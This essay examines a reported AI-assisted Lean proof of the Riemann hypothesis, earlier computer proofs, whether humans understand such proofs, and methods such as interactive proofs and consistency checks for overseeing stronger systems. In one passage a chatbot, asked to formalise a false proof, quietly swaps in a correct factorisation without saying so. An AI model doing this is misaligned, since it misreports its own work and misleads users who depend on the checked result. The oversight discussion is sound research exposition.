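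Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a similar conflict as one of the central ideas of the new proof. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, and this eventually leads to the exponent 1/2.

Alpöge replaces repeated roots with a chain of *theta lifts*, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He says Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested a length of √X, where X is the range of numbers under study. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand lifts.

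Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He wrote that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He based his description of Claude's parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

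This account of who did what comes from an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, as CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* points out. Alpöge says a cynical reading of the timing is false. Accepting the proof itself doesn't require taking his word for it.

### How a proof assistant works

A theorem in Lean consists of a claim and a proof of it. Here is a very short one:

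`theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The claim is between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after `:=`. For the proof `rfl`, Lean computes both sides and checks that they have the same value. Longer proofs use earlier theorems, which rest on still earlier ones, down to definitions and a few axioms.

A person or an AI can write the proof, using any tools to find it. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the finished proof against the rules of logic. Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes this as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. Claude therefore doesn't need to be reliable, because a sound kernel will reject any proof that contains a logical mistake.

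But Lean can accept a file that doesn't prove what its author says it proves. The simplest way for this to happen is a misstated theorem. Lean pays no attention to what a theorem's name means, so it would accept this:

`theorem riemann_hypothesis : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

A subtler mistake would be to consider only values of s with a real part above 1, where the original sum converges. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the claim would be trivially true.

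Alpöge avoided this risk by proving a statement that other people had written. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, described it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is harmless because the zeta function has no value there. Mathlib supplies one only because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

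A file can also contain a hidden assumption:

`axiom trust_me : RiemannHypothesis`

`theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := trust_me`

Lean would accept this too, although it will list every axiom a theorem depends on if you ask. CzechCrunch reports that mathematicians recently found problems with the statements or assumptions in some Lean proofs OpenAI published.

Finally, the kernel might have a bug. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges. The main protection is that different people have written kernels in different programming languages and are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

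### How outsiders checked the files

Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both compiled all the files and ran several checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, none of which concerns primes or the zeta function. One lets you treat two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets you pick a member from any nonempty collection. The third lets you treat things as equal when a chosen rule relates them, as 1/2 and 2/4 are equal fractions.

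The table shows what some of the kernels and other proof checkers found.

| Checker | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Rubinstein | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rubinstein and Sutherland | Accepted the proof, in under 28 minutes on Sutherland's run |
| lean4lean | Sutherland | Accepted all the files, five of them only after he raised a limit on computing steps |
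| con-leche | Sutherland | Accepted the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |

Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The people running these checkers used an exported list of the proof's steps, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. The communities had written a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They judged the proof by four criteria from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before the announcement, so nobody could have tailored the criteria to this proof.

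Sutherland also tested whether the theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a good way to catch a misstatement, because a misstated theorem would probably not imply them. Some of his additional checks were still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the finished ones had found no errors.

These checks leave very little doubt that the hypothesis is true. For most published proofs, mathematicians rely on a few referees, who may miss something.

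### What people could do with a proof they didn't understand

Mathematicians had already proved many results on the assumption that the generalised hypothesis is true, and all of these became theorems at once. One concerns a fast test for whether a number n is prime, which repeats a simple calculation with different starting numbers, called bases. If the generalised hypothesis is true, trying every base up to 2(ln n)² is guaranteed to give the right answer. For a number with 100 digits, that means at most about 106,000 tries. Programmers can now rely on this guarantee without knowing why the hypothesis holds, much as people could use the oracle's vaccine.

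The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solution must appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and that at least two years must pass after publication. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it set these rules before the age of AI, according to TRT Haber's *Clay Matematik Enstitüsü, 167 yıllık matematik probleminin yapay zekayla çözüldüğü iddiasını araştırıyor*.

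The institute has since moved the hypothesis from its list of "Unsolved problems" to "Active problems". The HeadTopics headline *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* presents the move as recognition of the solution, but the article describes only the start of a review.

### From 17 million lines to 113,000

Many early reports said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, a figure Alpöge himself had given as his reason for releasing only the Lean files. On 23 November he posted that the figure was a joke and apologised for the reactions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he also said the Lean code compiled but contained a lot of obvious junk.

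The code was about seven times the size of Mathlib, and IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 証明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files contained any comments. Large Lean projects sometimes start from a "blueprint", a map of every statement and the others it depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend used one to work on the prime number theorem, which describes how quickly primes become rarer. Anyone trying to understand Alpöge's files had to make their own map.

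A volunteer project called rh-trim did so, and found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including much established mathematics that an author would cite in a normal paper but that nobody had yet written in Lean. The project also tried to delete everything that the final theorems never used, but this removed at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

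On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions. Claude wrote all the code and documentation under the researchers' direction. Sernau said that they had expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that spanned the original files, and then repackaged it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, so the original had contained unnecessarily long routes to things it needed as well as unused code.

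The last column of the table shows how long each version would take to read at one minute per line, for eight hours every day.

| Version | Lines | Files | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 175,187 | 99 years |
| Readable | 477,000 | 801 | 2.7 years |
| Compact | 113,000 | 792 | 8 months |

The compact version is about 150 times shorter than the original, counting comments and blank lines in both. News reports often give its length as 76,000 lines, which would make it 229 times shorter, but that line count leaves out comments and blank lines. IT之家 estimates that it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, but bases this on the 250,000-page figure that Alpöge later called a joke.

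Rubinstein had checked the compact version by 26 November, and six kernels accepted it. Its five theorems are identical to those of the original. When it came out, no mathematician had read it all the way through.

### From code to explanation

Rubinstein has also been writing an account that number theorists can read, with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. His first draft, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's draft had 265. The account covers only the original Riemann hypothesis, which it derives from an upper bound on a weighted count of primes and their powers, together with two estimates for related functions.

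The draft proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses in the terms of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. The kernels have checked the complete argument, so these gaps are only in the explanation. A reader of the draft can't yet see why the thirteen hypotheses hold.

It does work through the simplest case in full. This concerns the lemniscate, a curve like a figure eight, which has a close connection with the equation

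y² = x³ − x

The equation has an unusual symmetry. If you replace x with −x and y with iy, where i² = −1, both sides change sign and the equation is still true. Mathematicians call this *complex multiplication* and have studied such curves since the 19th century, so at least some of the mathematics in the proof was familiar.

Root.cz reports that Rubinstein has also explained the basic argument in 15 steps. Others have produced much longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language, one of 1,687 pages and another, by Bartosz Naskręcki, of 1,155. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent mathematician has fully reviewed either. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, expects that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version in under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000.

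### Who knew what on 20 November?

If knowledge is true belief with a good justification, Alpöge probably knew that the hypothesis was true, because he and Claude had already checked the argument in Lean. His readers could know it too, by testimony, after the independent checks a day later, even if they couldn't follow any of the argument's steps.

Alpöge also understood part of the argument. He could explain how it was related to Stepanov's and what had to replace the repeated roots. But he said he had little mastery of the advanced mathematics in some of the parts Claude had worked out. He understood what the results in those parts meant better than he understood how they were proved.

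Like the chess endgame table, the kernel worked perfectly but contained no ideas about the subject, and it would have checked 17 million lines of geometry the same way.

It is difficult to say whether Claude understood the proof. Claude adapted Stepanov's method to a setting without calculus and later found different arguments for parts of the proof, both of which we expect from someone who understands why the method works. It also wrote explanations of the shorter version. A person who had done all this would almost certainly understand the proof.

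On the other hand, Lean makes it possible to succeed by trial and error. A system can propose many steps and keep only those that pass, and the finished proof won't show how many failed. The junk in the original code suggests that at least some of the work was done this way. Claude's failure earlier in the year may also mean that Alpöge's direction was crucial. But UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана* reports that he used an unreleased version of Claude, so the newer model may have been better.

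A changed-conditions test could help show whether Claude understands the proof. Someone could ask Claude, without letting it run Lean, what would happen to the final bound if the chain had half as many theta lifts, or which step would fail for another kind of function. Mathematicians could then use Lean to check its answers. If Claude were reliably right, it would be hard to argue that it had only stumbled on steps that passed Lean's checks. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

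So on 20 November at least one person knew that the hypothesis was true, but no human fully understood why, and it is an open question whether Claude did.

### Which kind of "beyond human grasp"?

The proof was new to humans, and its original form was too long to survey because one person would have needed a lifetime to read it. Every line was ordinary text, so humans could perceive all of it.

The proof's length was little evidence of how hard the underlying reason was to grasp. A proof of 17 million lines shows only that the shortest proof is no longer than that, just as a long program for producing some data doesn't show that the data are complex. Five days later the shortest known proof was 113,000 lines long, and a much shorter one may still be found.

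The shortening is only modest evidence against the idea that the proof was beyond human understanding. Claude shortened the proof, so the result doesn't show that any person understood it. A shorter proof also isn't always easier to follow, and even ten pages could contain an idea that nobody can grasp. Sernau's readable version is about four times as long as his compact one because explanations take space.

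Rubinstein's draft is better evidence. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein, a number theorist, had used AI assistance to reduce the main bound to thirteen statements in terms his colleagues already use. If the proof depended on something no human could grasp, it would have to be in the reasons those statements are true, and nothing found so far suggests that it is. Some of the statements remain unexplained after a few weeks, but this doesn't indicate a permanent limit on human understanding, since mathematicians often need years to absorb a difficult proof by a human colleague.

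Extending the method is a harder test of understanding than retelling it. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had adapted the proof to a wider class of zeta functions. Its version takes three published theorems as extra axioms, and Root.cz reported that somebody still had to check that the axioms match the theorems as published. Even if they do, the extension will show only that the method works for the wider class. Mathematicians will have better evidence of their own understanding when they can predict, before running Lean, which functions the method covers and where it fails.

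## Other computer and AI proofs: how far human understanding followed

As with the Riemann hypothesis later, mathematicians accepted the four-colour theorem before anyone had read the whole proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it with the help of a computer in 1976, and philosophers were soon arguing about what kind of knowledge such a proof provides.

### Four colours and thousands of cases

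According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* describes how the proof splits the problem into thousands of small cases, which computer programs check.

A person can follow Appel and Haken's strategy. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. It can't contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If you merged that country into a neighbour, the smaller map would need only four colours. When you put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three of the four, leaving one free. Appel and Haken looked for a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them, but the smallest five-colour map can't contain any, for reasons like this. Such a list proves that no map needs five colours.

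To show that every map contains something on the list, Appel and Haken gave each country points. Suppose a map covers a globe and exactly three countries meet at every corner. A country with n borders gets 6 − n points, and by Euler's formula, the points always total 12. For example, a cube's six faces have four borders each, so they get 6 × 2 = 12 points. Appel and Haken then moved points between neighbouring countries by fixed rules, which can't change the total, and worked out what must surround a country that still has points at the end. Graph theorists call this *discharging*. The list grew to nearly 2,000 arrangements, and the computer needed about 1,200 hours to rule them out.

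In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this proof changes what mathematical knowledge is. Until then, a mathematician could *survey* a proof, meaning go through it and check that each step follows. But belief in the four-colour theorem depends partly on trusting that a machine worked properly, which is an empirical matter. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, who proves many theorems in the normal way but later starts saying only that he has verified a proof too long to include. The other Martians are so impressed by him that they come to accept "Simon says" as a way to establish a theorem.

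Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not what makes it a proof. On that view, the computer changed only the method of checking. Others reply that some human proofs are also too long for one person to hold in mind. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind cites the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. Its proof runs to roughly 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and mathematicians did not fill a known gap until 2004.

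The classification shows that mathematicians never required one person to understand a whole proof. But somebody understood each part, so the proof meets Heidari and Mohseni's condition that a group's grasp must be spread among its members. No group grasped the computer's cases in the four-colour proof in this way.

The computer's reliability turned out to be a less serious problem. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found an error in the part of the proof that people had worked out by hand, and Appel and Haken repaired it. A simpler proof in the 1990s needed only 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking a version in a proof assistant. All these versions still need a computer. However, graph theorists did absorb the method of discharging and have used it to prove many other theorems about colouring.

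### A disproof that people reused within a week

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly distance 1 apart. A 10 × 10 grid with spacing 1 has 180 such pairs. If you shrink the grid so that five steps make a distance of 1, there are 268, because moving three steps across and four up also covers a distance of five. Erdős conjectured that even the best arrangements do only slightly better than a number proportional to n. More exactly, for any ε > 0, the number of pairs should stay below

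n^(1+ε)

once n is large enough.

The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026. A week later, human researchers had adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture.

That is good evidence that people understood the technique. To use it on a different problem, they had to identify which part of the argument was essential and see that it would still work there. Knowing only that Erdős was wrong wouldn't have helped them. The idea was therefore new to humans for only a very short time.

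### Navier–Stokes: a verified theorem and an unverified paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main one is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f an outside force such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side lists what causes it. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time.

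OpenAI announced a proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, found the proof after 88 hours, and translating it into Lean took another 17. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

The proof uses the force f, which the official problem allows. This lets you start with a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force it requires. This is difficult because the force must stay smooth while the speed grows without limit, so the enormous terms in the equation have to cancel almost perfectly. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing a method for building such forces. But most experts want to know what happens when f = 0. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that on 17 September three mathematicians posted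 a proof that OpenAI's method can never settle that case.

So within ten days, people could prove what would happen to the method under changed conditions, which is a sign of real understanding. But they may have learned more from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work than from OpenAI's 166-page paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

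There is also a problem with the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it doesn't follow the argument in the paper. They illustrate how this can happen with a small example. The claim is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

which is true. They gave a chatbot a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. (At x = 0 the factorisation gives −1, but the original expression gives 1.) The chatbot quietly used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the false proof was sound.

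In the Navier–Stokes case, one step in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by assuming control of m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean code assumes m + 5, so it proves a weaker result than the paper's. At another step, both the bound and its proof are different. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

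The theorem about forced fluids is therefore very probably true. But mathematicians who work through the paper to understand the result are studying an argument that no computer has checked.

On 20 November, the day he released the Riemann proof, Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. It claims a blow-up with no outside force, the case experts care about most. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two have not released. Two days after the announcement, nobody outside the team had checked the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

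### Hundreds of manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. By the middle of the month, OpenAI listed 300 of the remaining 719 main results (about 42%) as written in Lean. Experts found impressive work among the manuscripts, but also mistakes and unreadable text, according to Vedomosti's Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

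The same month, OpenAI announced a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which predicts when certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that the proof removed some technical complications from his research, but he told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) adds that the proof hasn't yet passed checking.

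OpenAI has released even less about its work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles. The company says a model has proved that the theory rests on a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another problem with a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

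The table shows the latest reported position for each result.

| Result | Is the proof correct? | How much have people absorbed? |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem (1976) | Yes, checked in a proof assistant | The strategy, but not every case |
| Unit distance disproof (May 2026) | Mathematicians have accepted it and built on it | Enough to reuse the technique |
| Navier–Stokes with a force (September) | Lean accepts a proof, but not the one in the paper | Little of the paper; they know a limit of the method |
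| 719 manuscripts (October) | 300 results are in Lean; the rest are less certain | Varies widely; some are unreadable |
| Special case of Hodge (October) | Unchecked | Possibly nothing |
| Yang–Mills existence (October) | Unknown | Outsiders can't read it |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (November) | Outsiders hadn't checked it | Too early to say |

### What mathematicians say is missing

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." In a 1994 essay, Thurston wrote that the controversy over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought people also wanted to understand it.

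The essay also describes Thurston's early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved a series of theorems quickly, but other mathematicians found his papers hard to learn from, and within a few years many had left the subject. In his next field he spent much more time explaining how he thought, and others went on to prove results of their own. Correct theorems produced too quickly can therefore drive people out of a field, even when a human proves them.

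In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a letter that he and 24 other Fields medallists had signed on 11 September. They argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A person's solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until they could go into a textbook. The medallists say AI companies now use such problems as a benchmark and often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

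If they are right, famous problems have the same weakness as the bar exam, which is a better test of people than of machines.

Tao developed the argument in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He said improving problem-solving alone was now harming mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore the surrounding area but aren't the destination. In his view, failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, and they may never happen if a solution arrives too early.

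### The case that understanding will follow

Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the medallists' objections to seem weaker over time. He argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, and that a group of them can interpret an AI's proof over time, as they do with difficult human proofs. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, takes a similar view of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH), writing that a proof and an understanding of it are now clearly different things, but that "now the work on RH can begin".

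M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, points out that mathematicians themselves have rewarded output for decades by counting papers. He thinks it would be strange to blame machines for becoming so efficient at producing that output.

The optimists have some support from history. Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and other mathematicians took until 2001 to extend his methods to the full conjecture behind it, even though Wiles was available to explain his ideas throughout. So a few months without much progress on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is weak evidence that people won't come to understand it.

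But mathematicians had only one proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to understand, whereas OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in a day. In a talk earlier in 2026, Tao warned that results could arrive faster than people can review them. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, fears that the literature could grow enormously while the community that really understands it disappears. Mathematicians will probably come to understand the most famous results, because so many of them want to, but that is much less certain for a minor result in a manuscript that nobody needs to read.

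### Reuse as a sign of understanding

A good sign that people understand a proof is that they use its idea to prove something the original proof didn't cover. Researchers could measure this by recording how long after publication someone first adapts the argument, how many such results follow, and how different the new problems are from the old one.

They would have to distinguish adapting a proof's argument from using the theorem alone. Kim could use the Hodge result in his work without knowing why it holds, whereas the researchers who adapted the unit distance technique needed the argument itself. A citation count would include both kinds of use without distinguishing them.

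A paper's definitions may be more reusable than its theorem. Bessis says the real innovation in one of his papers was two definitions, which made the theorem they were meant for easy to prove. The definitions later appeared in a 700-page book by others, and Bessis used one of them to solve a well-known problem. A machine-written proof with no helpful definitions could therefore be correct and still leave people very little to build on.

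Lack of reuse is harder to interpret. A well-understood proof may have no other application, or a problem it could help solve may not have come up yet. Reuse can also be misleading, because an AI could adapt the argument while the person who publishes the result understands neither version.

A controlled experiment would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could give one group of mathematicians a theorem and its proof, give another group only the theorem, and ask both to solve a related problem without AI. If the first group did better, they would have learned something from the proof beyond the fact that the theorem is true. The hardest part would be finding a problem that neither group had seen and that a person could solve in the time available.

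## How a weaker overseer can test a stronger system

Mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof they can't follow, but most claims AI systems make can't be written in Lean. Researchers have looked for other ways to test a system that knows more than its overseer, including a question-and-answer game with a mathematical guarantee.

### Twenty right answers

Mathematicians call a set of points joined by lines a *graph*. Suppose a machine claims that two graphs, A and B, are really different, and not the same graph with its points renamed. In this small example, both have six points and six lines, and every point has two neighbours:

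| | Lines |
|---|---|
| Graph A | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 |
| Graph B | 1–2, 2–3, 3–1, 4–5, 5–6, 6–4 |
| A shuffled copy | 4–6, 6–1, 1–4, 2–5, 5–3, 3–2 |

If you draw them, you can see that A is a ring and B is two triangles. But nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be fast for all large graphs, so imagine a checker who can't tell A from B. The checker can test the machine's claim like this:

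1. Toss a coin in secret to choose A or B.
2. Rename the points of the chosen graph at random and show the machine the result.
3. Ask the machine which graph it came from.
4. Repeat 20 times.

The shuffled copy in the table contains two triangles (1, 4, 6 and 2, 3, 5), so the machine answers "B". If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough machine is always right. If they are the same graph in disguise, any shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even the most powerful machine can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times is

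(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million.

After 20 right answers, the checker can be confident that the graphs differ without having to trust the machine. But the game only tests whether that claim is true, so the checker hasn't learned why the graphs differ. The machine never mentioned triangles, and the checker already knew every answer it gave.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* like this in 1985. An honest machine can convince the checker of a true claim, while a dishonest one has only a tiny chance of convincing the checker of a false one. Adi Shamir later completed a proof that the method works for any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take billions of years. But the problem must have an exact mathematical form, which rules out questions like whether a drug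 is safe.

### When a machine counts as knowing something

A machine can also prove that it *knows* something, such as how to rename the points of one graph to get another. Cryptographers call this a *proof of knowledge*. They define knowing by imagining a second program, the *extractor*, which can run the machine and question it. The machine knows a solution if the extractor can recover one from it in a reasonable time. If W(x) is the set of correct solutions to a problem x, then every machine must satisfy

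P(extractor recovers a member of W(x)) ≥ P(machine convinces the checker) − κ

where κ, the *knowledge error*, allows for a machine that has no solution but gets lucky.

Suppose graphs G and H are identical except that their vertices have different names, and the machine claims it can turn one into the other. In each round, the machine makes a new copy with the vertices shuffled and shows it to the checker. The checker then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask how the copy matches G or how it matches H. A machine that has found the renaming can answer either question, but one that can't work it out can prepare for only one of them, so it fails half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million.

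The extractor gets both answers about the same copy by saving the machine's state after it has shown the copy. It asks about G, restores the saved state and asks about H. If point 1 of G became point 4 of the copy, and so did point 3 of H, then point 1 of G corresponds to point 3 of H. Matching every point this way gives the whole renaming. The real checker gets only one answer per copy, so it learns nothing about the renaming. The extractor's method is easy to use on software but impossible to use on a person, who can't be restored to an earlier state.

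This definition is precise, but meeting it takes much less than understanding. A file containing the renaming and a few lines of code to answer the questions would pass, though it couldn't explain anything or predict the effect of removing a line from G. The definition also requires a quick way to recognise a solution. Anyone can check a renaming, but nobody has a procedure that accepts only correct explanations of why men's and women's retinas differ. The diamond example has the same problem, because people can't check the reporter's answer.

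An overseer could adapt the shuffling game to test for something a little closer to understanding. For example, an engineer who can't fully follow a machine's design for a bridge could make two copies, secretly weaken one part in one of them, and ask the machine in a new session which copy is weaker and what would happen to it under load. She knows which copy she changed, so 20 right answers would rule out guessing, but not a shortcut such as noticing that one measurement looks out of place. The machine might also be good at finding the faults she adds but still have missed one of its own.

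### Contradictions without an answer key

Even if an overseer can't tell whether an answer is right, she can ask several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a general form for such checks. Let f(x) be the system's answer to x. If some inputs have a relation P to each other, and the true answers must therefore have a relation Q, then the system's answers should have it too:

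P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, a team can't win a tournament without getting through the first round. If a forecaster gives the team a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through the first round, at least one of these numbers is wrong, although we can't tell which.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on the chess program Leela, with settings that make it superhuman. Leela rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They looked for changes to a position that shouldn't affect who is winning.

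| Change | Positions tested | Ratings differed by more than 0.05 | Ratings differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 is about 180 positions where at least one of Leela's two estimates was badly wrong. In a position from a master-level game, it gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate dropped to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. A beginner could see that these two estimates contradict each other, even without knowing how to play the position.

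Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But a program that bred positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. As with KataGo's rings, ordinary testing can badly underestimate how many weaknesses a targeted search would find.

The language model GPT-4 contradicted itself far more often when it forecast events. In 11% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 120% or less than 80%. Fluri and colleagues reduced this to 3% by telling the model to consider both questions together. But it then gave clearly different answers to reworded questions 17% of the time, up from 12.5%, so fixing one kind of contradiction didn't make it more consistent in general.

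### Betting against a forecaster

Some contradictions are worse than others, and one way to compare them is by how much money a forecaster would be sure to lose by betting on its own predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given candidate wins. You can sell it one ticket for each candidate and collect $1.20. Only one of them can win, so you pay out at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*.

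Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used a more sensitive version, in which prices change as people bet. If the forecaster gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.010 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, and about 0.057 for p = 0.89 and q = 0.01. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the second value is nearly six times as large. That is sensible, since giving something a 1% chance instead of 11% is a much bigger mistake than giving it 60% instead of 50%.

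Paleka and colleagues studied whether a forecaster's contradictions can be used to estimate its accuracy before the events happen. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Forecasters that contradicted themselves more when combining conditional probabilities tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. But for the simple check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models may also just do better on both measures, without one causing the other.

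A forecaster can easily pass some of these checks without knowing anything. One that answers "50%" to every question passes seven of the ten that Paleka and colleagues used, including the one on opposites, though it fails the one on conditional probabilities. They also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. It removed many, but didn't reliably make the forecasts more accurate.

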